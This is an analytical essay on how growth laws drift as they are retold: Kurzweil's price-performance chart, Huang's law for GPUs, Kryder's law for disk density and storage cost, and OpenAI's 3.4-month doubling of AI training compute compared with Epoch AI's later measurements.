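The best-known price version of Moore's law is a chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. A later version of the chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, plots calculations per second per $1,000 on a logarithmic axis. Integrated circuits are the fifth paradigm, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil's source list includes a 1961 history of US Army computers, a 1996 magazine article and several hobbyists' chronologies from the web, so the points are mostly second-hand figures for machines that never ran a common program.

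Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, has reposted and extended the chart on his site, steve.blog, since at least *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). He plots only the frontier and says that thousands of machines lie below the line, including everything Intel made in the 15 years before 2024. Ordinary processors supply about thirty years of points, but in *Updating Moore's Law* (2016) the seven newest were all Nvidia GPUs. By *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), Tesla's Dojo, a chip built for neural networks, had taken the lead. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) adds more special-purpose chips and Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and whose 8-bit performance Jurvetson describes as optimised for AI. The dot at the top right is a prediction for 2026 of how a chip from the company Mythic would perform on a newer manufacturing process.

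The change of format was already visible in 2016, when the newest point was an Nvidia graphics card. In a comment under *115 Years of Moore's Law, Transcending Silicon* (2016), Jurvetson gave its speed as 11 trillion operations per second for $1,200, "perfectly on the line". Under *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), he wrote that his son could get "11 to 44 trillion (integer) calculations per second" from Nvidia's latest card. The figure varies by a factor of four, or two doublings, depending on what counts as a calculation.

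Two doublings hardly matter to the chart as a whole. It covers a 10²¹-fold improvement in 128 years, an average doubling time of 22.0 months, and removing a factor of four changes that to 22.7. Over a single decade, however, two doublings are more than a third of the number expected at the average rate. Someone who reads the last few points as the current trend can therefore still be misled, despite the century of data before them.

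Jurvetson is open about changing Moore's metric. He writes that Moore never gave the 18-month figure, calls his own version an abstraction and explains why he prefers it. Readers can more easily miss the chart's format and forecast, because he explains them in the text and people share the image without it. According to a comment under the 2024 post, it had 11 million views on X. Jurvetson also advises businesses to plan on 20 more years of the trend, which would mean a 1,900-fold gain at the chart's average rate.

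### Huang's law and the thousandfold gain

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Huang put the improvement at 25-fold every five years, or a doubling every 13 months. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* traces the name from Huang's keynote to a 2020 column by Christopher Mims in the *Wall Street Journal*, which stated that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years". Mims used data from Dally, whose slides show a 317-fold gain over eight years, whereas doubling every two years would have given only a 16-fold gain. The words "more than" make the column's statement true, but dropping them turns a doubling time of under 12 months into one of 24, so restating a trend can also understate it.

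In 2023, Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, on Nvidia's blog, reported a 1,000-fold improvement over ten years in single-GPU performance on AI inference, the running of trained models. The chart in Dally's slides starts with the K20X at 3.94 trillion operations per second and ends with the H100 at 4,000 trillion. Its axis counts 8-bit integer operations, but a label beside the K20X point shows that its figure is for 32-bit numbers. The H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zero and doubles peak speed if at least half the values are zeros in a set pattern.

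Dally divided the gain among four causes, whose factors multiply to 1,000. Taking logarithms shows how many of the ten doublings each cause contributed.

| Cause | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats (32 to 16 to 8 bits) | 16 | 4.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Finer manufacturing process (28 to 5 nanometres) | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |

Complex instructions do a block of matrix arithmetic at once. This saves energy because fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, twenty times as much as a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. Finer manufacturing, the mechanism behind the original Moore's law, supplied only slightly more than an eighth of the doublings.

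Removing the factor of 16 for formats raises the doubling time from 12 months to 20, and removing sparsity as well raises it to 24. But the factor of 16 doesn't match the chips' speeds. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* lists the H100 at 495 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its tensor cores, the units that do matrix arithmetic. Its 8-bit speed without sparsity is 2,000 trillion, only about four times as high. Dally's 16 is much closer to the saving in energy, since in his list an 8-bit integer multiplication takes about a sixteenth of the energy of a 32-bit one. The 16 is better read as a rough estimate of how much the formats contributed to the gain than as a ratio for converting speeds between formats.

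A comparison at 32 bits gives a 126-fold gain over the K20X, or a doubling every 17 months. Even this overstates the gain, because tensor cores do "32-bit" work in a trimmed format with the range of a 32-bit number but only the precision of a 16-bit one. On ordinary 32-bit units, the fastest chip in Epoch's data, Nvidia's L40, reached about 90 trillion operations per second. That is a 23-fold gain, or a doubling every 27 months, though the thousandfold and 126-fold figures for the same decade are also defensible.

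Later versions of the claim start from a different chip and end in a different format. At the Computex trade show in 2024, Nvidia reported a thousandfold gain in eight years, from the P100 of 2016 (19 trillion 16-bit operations per second) to the B200 of 2024 (20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity), which implies a doubling time of under ten months. A later set of Dally's slides, published by the National Academies, shows a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years, ending with the same B200, and raises the factor credited to number formats to 32. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the Computex version follows five chips across several formats and grows by 138% a year, against 73% for their fastest consistent series. They also point out that formats cannot keep shrinking, so the rate is a poor guide to the future even if it describes the past.

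None of these claims is about price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of Nvidia's best data-centre chip rose by 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, or nearly eightfold per decade. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in speed over a decade would be a gain of about 130-fold per dollar.

### Measured price-performance

Direct measurements of price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar buys, show much slower trends. The estimates below come from three studies and use peak speeds, with intervals in brackets where the study reports them.

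| Source | Chips and window | Number format | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 470 GPU models, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 30 (27–33) |
| Epoch AI | 26 of these common in AI work | 32-bit | 25 (18–38) |
| Epoch AI | 57 top performers among them | 32-bit | 35 (30–42) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs | 16-bit | 24 |
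| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs | 16-bit with sparsity | 21 |
| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for bit width | 21 (17–28) |

Over ten years, these rates compound to increases of between 11-fold and 52-fold. The most recent rate is an average over two periods of very different growth. Epoch found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

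The 16-bit trend of Del Sozzo and colleagues uses 32-bit speeds for Nvidia's GPUs from before 2016, because those chips had no 16-bit hardware. This is reasonable, since software on them had to do 16-bit work at 32-bit speed, but part of the measured growth is still a one-time gain from adding 16-bit hardware. The series also switches to tensor cores once they become available, while Epoch tracks them separately.

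Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Baily and colleagues, who reported that the cost of GPU computing fell by about 24% a year. But the two results nearly agree at 32 bits. A 24% fall in cost means about 32% more computing per dollar, and Del Sozzo and colleagues measured a 31% annual increase.

A restatement of the 16-bit trend is already in use. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI developers on a fixed budget can keep up with those whose spending grows every year. They estimate that hardware performance per dollar doubles every 2.25 years (27 months), which they attribute to Del Sozzo and colleagues. They specify 16-bit performance on top-performing data-centre GPUs without sparsity, which is more detail than most users of a trend provide. But the May 2026 revision of the GPU paper implies about 26 months for those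 chips, and 24 months for all data-centre GPUs. The 27-month figure probably comes from the first version, posted in January. The difference between 27 and 26 months is small, amounting to a 22-fold gain over ten years instead of a 24-fold one. It went unnoticed even though Neil Thompson is an author of both papers.

### The same two chips at fixed and changing precision

Comparing the P100 of 2016 with the B300 of 2025 shows how much the choice of number format can matter when the hardware and prices stay the same. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the chips' speeds. Epoch estimates that the GB300, a version of the B300, costs 5.5 times the P100's launch price after adjusting for inflation. The comparison always uses the P100's 16-bit speed, 19 trillion operations per second.

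| B300 operations counted | Trillions per second | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Doubling time per dollar, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 118× | 22× | 24 |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | 237× | 43× | 20 |
| 4-bit | 14,000 | 737× | 134× | 15 |
| 4-bit, each counted as a quarter | 3,500 | 184× | 33× | 21 |

At fixed precision, performance per dollar doubles every 24 months. If analysts let the number format shrink from 16 bits to 4, it appears to double every 15 months. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 30-fold gain and the second a 230-fold gain. Sustaining the faster rate would require a new source of growth, because going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

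The last row multiplies operations by their length in bits, an adjustment like Epoch's. This removes most, but not all, of the format effect. Halving the bits would normally double the speed, but the B300 runs 4-bit arithmetic 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, so a measure that takes each chip's best result still shows a gain from the move to 4 bits.

### Useful work per dollar

Jurvetson defends the broad version by arguing that chip customers "do not buy transistors". They buy speed and storage, and Our World in Data likewise notes that transistor counts don't matter to users in themselves. By the same argument, if a neural network's answers are as good with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, a chip that runs it four times as fast with 8-bit numbers is four times as useful to its owner, and an index fixed at 32 bits would miss the gain.

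Peak speed in the shortest available number format is a poor substitute for measuring the work itself. Nvidia reports that Blackwell chips trained a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips. That gain lies between two other measures of the change from the H100 to the B200: the figures behind Huang's law rise fivefold, while 16-bit speed little more than doubles. After allowing for rental prices, Nvidia puts the improvement in training per dollar at nearly twofold for chips released about two years apart, and using Epoch's purchase prices gives 1.8-fold. Even Nvidia's own test of useful work per dollar is therefore much closer to the 24-month trend than to Huang's law.

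Better software can make a chip do more useful work without changing its hardware figures. Dally's slides show up to a 2.5-fold speed-up from software alone in standard training tests on the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. A trend in peak operations per dollar would not include that gain.

What counts as useful also depends on the user. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia has been giving it less space on its chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit performance per dollar doubles only about every 14 years among data-centre GPUs with few 64-bit units. Nvidia's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300, its fastest AI chip of 2025, has few enough 64-bit units to belong in that group.

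## Kryder's law: hard-disk density and the 13-month doubling

Kryder's law, the storage industry's counterpart to Moore's law, is popularly stated as a doubling of hard-disk areal density (the number of bits per square inch of disk surface) every 13 months. BGR's *This Is What A 5MB Hard Drive Cost In The 1980s* and Futclick's *What is Kryder's Law?* both repeat that figure. Futclick traces the law to a 2005 article in *Scientific American*, but that article doesn't state a law or give a 13-month figure.

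### The numbers in the 2005 article

Chip Walter's *Kryder's Law*, published in Scientific American, profiles Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate and earlier the founder of a storage research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The phrase "Kryder's Law" appears only in the title, and neither man gives a doubling time for disks, but Walter reports enough figures to calculate several.

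| Walter's figures | Growth | Time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density since the first disk drive, 1956–2005 | 50 million-fold | 49 years | 23 months |
| Density over the last stretch, about 1990–2005 | 1,000-fold | 15 years | 18 months |
| Laboratory demonstration, from 1990 | 40-fold | 4 years | 9 months |
| Kryder's expectation from 2005 | 110 to 400–500 gigabits | 4 years | 22–26 months |

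By Walter's numbers, disk density doubled every 18 months, the same rate that the article's subtitle gives for processor speed and calls "a snail's pace" beside the growth of disks. The comparison failed because the 18-month figure for processors had itself drifted from Moore's law. Disk density did grow faster than transistor counts, which double about every two years. Over fifteen years, disk density grew a thousandfold, compared with about 180-fold for transistor counts.

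Disk density's lead over transistor counts was temporary. The Computer History Museum's *Moore's "Law" prevails for 50 years* reports that from 1957 to 2015, disk density and the number of transistors on the largest microprocessors both grew about 41% a year, doubling every two years.

The nine-month figure is the least useful because it compares typical densities in 1990 with what Kryder's research centre could achieve in a laboratory four years later. Laboratory records can be far ahead of products. In *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead*, Rosenthal (2025) concludes from a graph by two IBM researchers that the density of disks then on sale had first been demonstrated in 2012.

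Kryder himself expected slower growth than in the previous fifteen years. In slides for a talk, Kryder (2006) planned one-inch drives with 133 gigabits per square inch in 2006, 500 in 2010 and 2,000 in 2014. That is a doubling every 24.5 months, or 40% a year, roughly the rate of Moore's law.

### Where the 13 months came from

The 13-month figure was in print by November 2008. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) defines the law as a density that "increases by a factor of 1,000 every 10.5 years" and correctly converts this into a doubling every 13 months (12.6 before rounding). Walter had written that disks improved 1,000-fold "inside of a decade and a half", and somebody probably misread this as ten and a half years. This is an inference, but both articles give a factor of 1,000, and nothing else in Walter's article leads to 10.5 years.

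Doubling every 13 months is growth of 90% a year, which *Network Computing* then turned into a "target" of 100% a year. It reported that density had grown by only 30% to 40% a year since about 2005 and concluded that the industry had not come close to Kryder's law, although Kryder had planned for growth in about that range.

Hard-disk density did double every year for a short time. Grochowski and Halem (2003), in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, plotted the density of IBM's drives since 1956 and found yearly growth of 25%, then 60%, then about 100%. The faster rates came with new kinds of read head. Kryder (2001), in *Future Directions in Magnetic Storage Technology*, also reported recent growth of more than 100% a year. Grochowski and Halem wrote that this pace "must surely slow", and it did. StorageNewsletter gives growth of over 100% a year for the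 late 1990s and about 39% for the early 2000s. A 13-month doubling would therefore fairly describe a few years around 2000, but yearly doubling had ended before the law was named.

The same change of pace had made an earlier forecast of Kryder's too low. APS News' *Researchers Explore Alternatives for Future Data Storage* (1995) reports his estimate that disks could reach 10 gigabits per square inch by 2001 if growth continued at 60% a year. By his 2001 account, density had risen more than 10-million-fold since the first drives, which puts it above 20 gigabits per square inch.

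Other sources state the law differently. DevX's *Kryder's Law* gives a doubling time of 18 months in its definition and "18 months to two years" a few lines later. Physics World gives growth of 40% a year. Over ten years, doubling every 13 months means 600-fold growth, doubling every 18 months means 100-fold, and 40% a year means 29-fold.

### From density to capacity to price

The metric drifted too, starting with Walter, who wrote that disks had increased their "capacity" 1,000-fold when his figures were for density. A Wikipedia chart once named "KrydersLaw.png", now *Hard drive capacity over time.svg* on Wikimedia Commons, plots the capacity of personal computer drives in gigabytes. Besides density, capacity depends on the size and number of disks in a drive, so manufacturers can add disks when density stalls. They did this in the 2010s, according to the drive distributor Horizon Technology.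 Seagate released its first 6-terabyte drive in 2014 and its first 18-terabyte drive in 2020, which is growth of 20% a year, more than twice the rate for density.

*The Register*'s *Kryder's law craps out*, from 2014, goes further and extends the law to price. It first describes the law as a promise that disk storage "will keep on getting cheaper", then as density more than doubling every two years. The second version is unusually close to Walter's figures, although *The Register* miscounts the time from 1956 to 2005 as 41 years.

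Density and price are linked, but a percentage for one can't stand in for the other. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn of IBM set out the relation. If density grows by a fraction α each year and a square inch of disk always costs the same to make, the cost per bit falls each year by

β = α/(1 + α)

A 40% increase in density therefore lowers the cost per bit by 29%, and doubling the density halves it. To lower the cost by 40% a year, density would have to grow by 67% a year.

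The distinction matters because "40%" is commonly used for both rates. David Rosenthal, an engineer who co-founded a Stanford library programme for preserving digital journals, uses "Kryder rate" for the yearly percentage fall in price per gigabyte. In *The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems* (2016), he puts it at 30–40% for the thirty years to 2010. A reader who mistakes his 40% for density growth, or Kryder's 40% for a fall in price, will be wrong by a factor of nearly six after a decade.

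The constant cost per square inch is also only an approximation. Rosenthal (2013) reports a calculation that rising density accounted for about three quarters of the past fall in cost per byte. In IBM's figures for 2012 to 2025, density rises 8.5% a year and price falls 13% a year, which implies a share closer to three fifths.

### The forecast for 2020

In 2009 Kryder, by then back at Carnegie Mellon, and his student Chang Soo Kim asked whether any of 13 new memory technologies could displace hard disks by 2020. For comparison, Kryder and Kim (2009) assumed in *After Hard Drives* that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year. On that assumption, a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40.

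Retellings soon dropped the forecast's conditions. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a report on the study by the news site PhysOrg, keeps the assumption and the $40 but gives the capacity as "more than 14 TB". *The Register* later gave the figure as more than 40 terabytes and credited it to PhysOrg. Horizon Technology writes that Kryder "foresaw reaching 40TB by 2020", without the assumption or the size of the drive. In this shortened form, the forecast looks too high by a factor of about two compared with Seagate's 18-terabyte drive of 2020. The actual error was much larger, because Seagate needed a bigger drive with more disks to reach 18 terabytes.

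Density gives a cleaner test. The projections below all start from 110 gigabits per square inch, the density of the drives Seagate was shipping in 2005. The actual figures for 2014 come from the Computer History Museum, and those for 2025 come from Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) in *Data Storage Trends*, IBM's yearly review of the storage industry.

| Rate applied from 2005 | Gigabits per square inch, 2014 | Gigabits per square inch, 2025 |
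|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 13 months (popular law) | 35,000 | 40 million |
| Doubling every 18 months (Walter's 1990–2005 figures) | 7,000 | 1.1 million |
| Doubling every 23 months (Walter's 1956–2005 figures) | 2,900 | 150,000 |
| 40% a year (Kryder) | 2,300 | 92,000 |
| Actual | 1,000 | 2,130 |

By 2014 the popular 13-month doubling law overestimated hard-disk density by a factor of 35, and Kryder's rate overestimated it by a factor of 2.3. Most of the popular law's error at that point came from misquotation. By 2025 even Kryder's rate was too high by a factor of 43 because growth had slowed.

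### Density and price in 2025 and 2026

Lauhoff and Shahidi put disk density growth between 2012 and 2025 at 8.5% a year, a doubling every eight and a half years. Rosenthal (2026), in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, gives around 11% a year since about 2010 from the same slides, which would be a doubling every six and a half years. The earlier starting point may explain some of the difference. Disks reached 2,000 gigabits per square inch about eleven years after 2014, the year Kryder had planned for.

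Kryder's plan depended on heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). As bits shrink, their magnetisation becomes unstable. More stable materials are harder to write to, so a HAMR drive briefly heats each spot while writing. A 2008 Seagate roadmap showed HAMR replacing the existing technology in 2009, and in 2016 the trade press expected the first drives in 2017. Seagate has shipped them in quantity only since early 2025, and by 2026 it had begun shipping 40-terabyte models. Rosenthal thinks HAMR could speed up density growth considerably, though he also points out how late it was.

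Disk storage cost an average of about $15 per terabyte in 2025, or $600 for 40 terabytes, after falling by 13% a year since 2012. Lauhoff and Shahidi calculated this average by dividing the industry's revenue by the bits it shipped, so it covers every kind of drive, whereas their density figure is for the densest product on sale. Backblaze, a storage company that buys drives in bulk, reports a similar price in *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*. It paid $114 per terabyte in 2009 and $14 in November 2022. The company then expected the price to reach $10 by mid-2025, according to Maruccia's *Hard drives are expected to reach a penny per gigabyte by mid-2025*.

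Prices have since risen. In September 2025 Rosenthal reported that demand from AI companies had lengthened delivery times for high-capacity drives to more than a year, and that the manufacturer Western Digital was raising prices on all its drives. By June 2026 he was describing hard-drive prices as "skyrocketing". The 2025 average predates much of that rise.

### Paying to keep data for ever

Libraries and archives had built the old rate into their plans. Suppose an archive buys disks for an amount C, replaces them every n years, and the price of the same capacity falls by a fraction k each year. The cost of all the purchases, continued indefinitely, is

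C + Cq + Cq² + … = C/(1 − q), where q = (1 − k)ⁿ

If disks are replaced every four years, the total disk cost of keeping data indefinitely is 1.15 times the first purchase when prices fall 40% a year and 1.3 times when they fall 30%. It is 1.7 times at 20%, 2.9 times at 10% and 5.4 times at 5%. If prices stop falling, the total grows without limit. The formula leaves out interest, electricity and staff, but it explains why people came to see long-term storage as nearly free, because at the old rates the first purchase made up most of the total.

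Rosenthal's fuller model gives the same result. In *Talk at Seagate* (2014) he calculated the endowment, a sum invested at the outset, that would give three copies of a 117-terabyte dataset a 95% chance of not running out of money in 100 years. Above a Kryder rate of 20–30%, the endowment is small and hardly depends on the exact rate. Below about 20%, it climbs steeply. Princeton University had planned an endowed storage service on the assumption that storage costs would fall 20% a year, which is close to where the steep climb begins. It calculated that the endowment should be twice the initial cost of storage, but it charged about 30 times the retail price of the drives. Rosenthal took this as a sign that somebody there doubted the analysis, although a service has costs besides drives.

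A slower fall in storage prices affects growing collections more. In another of Rosenthal's examples, the price of storage falls 20% a year, IT budgets grow 2% and the amount of new data grows about 40%. After ten years the archive is about a hundred times its original size but the price per byte has fallen only to a ninth, so storage that took 12% of the budget at the start takes all of it. If prices had kept falling by 40% a year, the same archive would have cost less than it did in the first year.

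Floods in Thailand in October 2011 knocked out 40% of the world's disk manufacturing and nearly doubled prices, and many people expected the old trend to return once the factories recovered. Rosenthal argued that the slowdown had already begun in 2010. He wrote that disk storage cost about seven times what it would have cost on the earlier trend by 2014, and that the ratio would be between 100 and 300 by 2020. If actual prices fell 10–20% a year, the 2020 range requires the earlier trend to be a price decline of about 50% a year, which is steeper than the 30–40% he gives as the historical rate. With a 40% annual decline, the ratio in 2020 would be between 40 and 80.

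His forecast of the actual price held up much better. Rosenthal (2017) checked it against what Backblaze paid for disks, which fell from about 5 cents per gigabyte in 2013 to about half that in 2017. That is a fall of about 16% a year, within his range of 10% to 20%. At the 13% a year that IBM measured for 2012 to 2025, the formula above puts the total cost at 2.3 times the first purchase. An archive that trusted a 30% rate in 2010 and set aside only 1.3 times would be short by about the price of its original disks.

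## AI training compute: OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling and later measurements

People usually quote AI's counterpart to Moore's law as "AI compute doubles every 3.4 months". The figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute (the total number of operations used to train one AI model) of 15 well-known models from 2012 to 2017. Later measurements mostly give a doubling time of five to six months, and people now quote the 3.4-month figure as the growth rate of things OpenAI never measured.

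### What OpenAI counted

The article's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind game-playing systems from late 2017. Amodei and Hernandez included results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. They counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation, whatever the number format, and estimated the operations actually performed instead of using the chips' peak speed. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

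They had two counting methods. If a paper described its model in enough detail, they counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. For AlexNet this gives

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

The 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The 3 covers the forward pass, which produces an answer, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network and takes about twice as much computation.

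The second method starts from the hardware. AlexNet's developers reported training it for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second. OpenAI assumed that the chips averaged a third of their peak:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations

The two methods give 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's own rounding, a difference of 7%. They agree less well for some other models, giving 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days for a 2016 system that searched automatically for network designs. For a Google translation system, OpenAI had to guess how much more compute the production version used than the published one. It chose a factor of about 32, the geometric mean of a range from 10 to 100. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

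Errors of that size change the doubling time only modestly. Training compute grew 300,000-fold in the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which is 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. If the AlexNet estimate was three times too low and the AlphaGo Zero estimate three times too high, the true doubling time would be 4.1 months. With the errors reversed, it would be 2.9 months. Such errors therefore can't explain why later studies found doubling times of five or six months.

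The selection rule has a much larger effect. OpenAI left recent results that needed little compute out of the trend and listed them in an appendix. One is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Training the Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used in the same year. A line from AlexNet to the Transformer has a doubling time of more than 14 months. The rule made sense because OpenAI wanted to measure how fast the largest training runs were growing, but the short version of the trend omits the word "largest".

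### The corrected comparison with Moore's law

OpenAI later changed the article's opening sentence. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which the research group AI Impacts published a day after OpenAI's article, preserves the original wording.

| | First wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of training compute | 3.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Doubling time of Moore's law | 18 months | 2 years |
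| Growth at the Moore's law rate since 2012 | 12-fold | 7-fold |
| Growth in training compute since 2012 | More than 300,000-fold | More than 300,000-fold |

OpenAI revised the doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months without changing the data. The chart's original caption, which AI Impacts also copied, gave 3.43 months, so 3.4 is the better rounding. Even so, growth at the two rates differs by a factor of two after ten years. OpenAI made a larger change to the baseline, replacing the 18-month version of Moore's law, which Moore never stated, with the two-year version. Its growth figures for both versions are about right for five and a half years.

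The first wording had already spread. Synced's news report of 17 May, *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), repeated the 18-month figure and applied it to transistors per square inch, so both the rate and the metric were wrong.

OpenAI marked the new two-year figure as a correction in a footnote, so the change is a revision rather than drift. But the article kept its original date of May 2018, so two writers can cite the same article and date for different numbers. Copies can also omit the footnote. The copy on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website has the new sentence and four of the article's other notes, but not the correction.

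OpenAI also published an addendum with models going back to 1959. In these data, training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, though the older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), restates both trends and describes Moore's law as a two-year doubling of a chip's computational power. This applies Moore's rate to computational power, which Dave House had said would double every 18 months.

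### The same trend with more models and more years

Epoch AI published its first estimate of the trend in 2022, and its researchers investigated why their result differed from OpenAI's. They used 93 models from AlexNet to February 2022, and fitted the trend separately for different time periods and for ordinary and large-scale models. The large-scale group starts with an early version of AlphaGo in 2015.

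| Window | Models | Doubling time, months (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 2012–Dec 2017 | All | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
| Sep 2012–Dec 2017 | Ordinary | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) |
| Sep 2015–Dec 2017 | Large-scale | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
| Dec 2017–Feb 2022 | All | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |
| Dec 2017–Feb 2022 | Ordinary | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) |
| Dec 2017–Feb 2022 | Large-scale | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
| Sep 2012–Feb 2022 | All | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
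| Sep 2015–Feb 2022 | Large-scale | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

The top row, based on a separately collected set of 31 models, nearly matches OpenAI's result, so 3.4 months was a fair measurement for the period it covered. The other figures all come from the same database and range from 3.0 to 10.7 months. Over five years, compute would grow a millionfold at the fastest of these rates and about 50-fold at the slowest.

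The doubling time for the whole window, 5.7 months, is longer than for either half because the two fitted lines don't meet. The line for 2012 to 2017 ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the next one starts about twenty times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹. Among large-scale models, the gap is a factor of about thirty. OpenAI's window ended with the AlphaGo systems, which used far more compute than anything else of their day. AlphaGo Zero remained the largest model in the database for almost four years, so it steepens a line that ends with it and flattens one that starts with it.

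Epoch's researchers favoured the explanation that OpenAI had mixed two trends, one for ordinary models and a higher one for a few expensive projects. In their 2024 update, they instead defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at the time of release, and explained why they had dropped the earlier definition. They also gave rates for several groups of models. The last row of the table below shows Epoch's newest figure, from a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, with the interval from Epoch's list of key findings.

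| Models | Window | Growth per year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable language models | Jun 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 |
| Frontier models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 |
| Frontier models, with both | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 7.0 |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 |
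| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× (4–6) | 5.2 |

Two models change the estimated doubling time since 2018 from 5.8 months to 7.0. Epoch prefers to leave them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which is unusual for machine learning. Leaving them out makes sense for forecasting language models, but it removes the two points that contributed most to the steepness of OpenAI's trend line.

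Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018 with or without them. Epoch's tentative explanation is that earlier experiments used little of the available computing power, so researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that it worked. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. The first row of the table fits this explanation. Language models started with far less compute than game-playing systems, and their compute grew almost as fast as OpenAI's trend until they reached the frontier around 2020, when growth slowed to about 5× a year.

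Epoch recommends summarising recent growth as 4–5× a year. As a check, it projected forward from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took 3 × 10²³ operations to train. At those rates, the largest model in March 2023 would have taken between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released that month, is 2 × 10²⁵. However, the data used to calculate the rates included GPT-4, which weakens the check. Data from before GPT-3 would have given 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier ones.

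### Extending the 3.4-month line to Grok 4

The largest known training run in Epoch's list of key findings is Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released the model in July 2025. The table below shows how far projections using each doubling time miss that figure when they start from AlphaGo Zero (October 2017, about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, or 300,000 times AlexNet) and from GPT-3 (May 2020).

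| Doubling time | Projection from AlphaGo Zero | Projection from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 51,000 times too high | 185 times too high |
| 5.7 months (all models, 2012–2022) | 24 times too high | 1.1 times too high |
| 5.8 months (4.2× a year, frontier since 2018) | 20 times too high | About right |
| 10.7 months (large-scale models, 2015–2022) | 8 times too low | 30 times too low |

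OpenAI's line projects 2.6 × 10³¹ operations for July 2025, far more than Grok 4 used. Most of the error comes from the growth rate, but the starting point also matters. Even a rate that almost exactly links GPT-3 to Grok 4 gives a projection 20 times too high when it starts from AlphaGo Zero, because that system used so much compute for its time. From AlexNet to Grok 4, compute doubled every 5.2 months on average, the same as Epoch's current figure.

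The 3.4-month doubling could not have lasted. Amodei and Hernandez believed that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 cost less than $10 million, and they estimated the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. If that hardware cost $5 million, runs stayed equally long, and price-performance doubled every 24 months, a run that kept pace with the trend would have needed $1 trillion of hardware by early 2024.

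OpenAI's article did not project that far. It warned that past trends could not show how long this one would last and that cost would eventually limit it, but argued against being confident that it would stop in the short term. Growth did continue, at about half the old rate in doublings per year.

### Other quantities called compute

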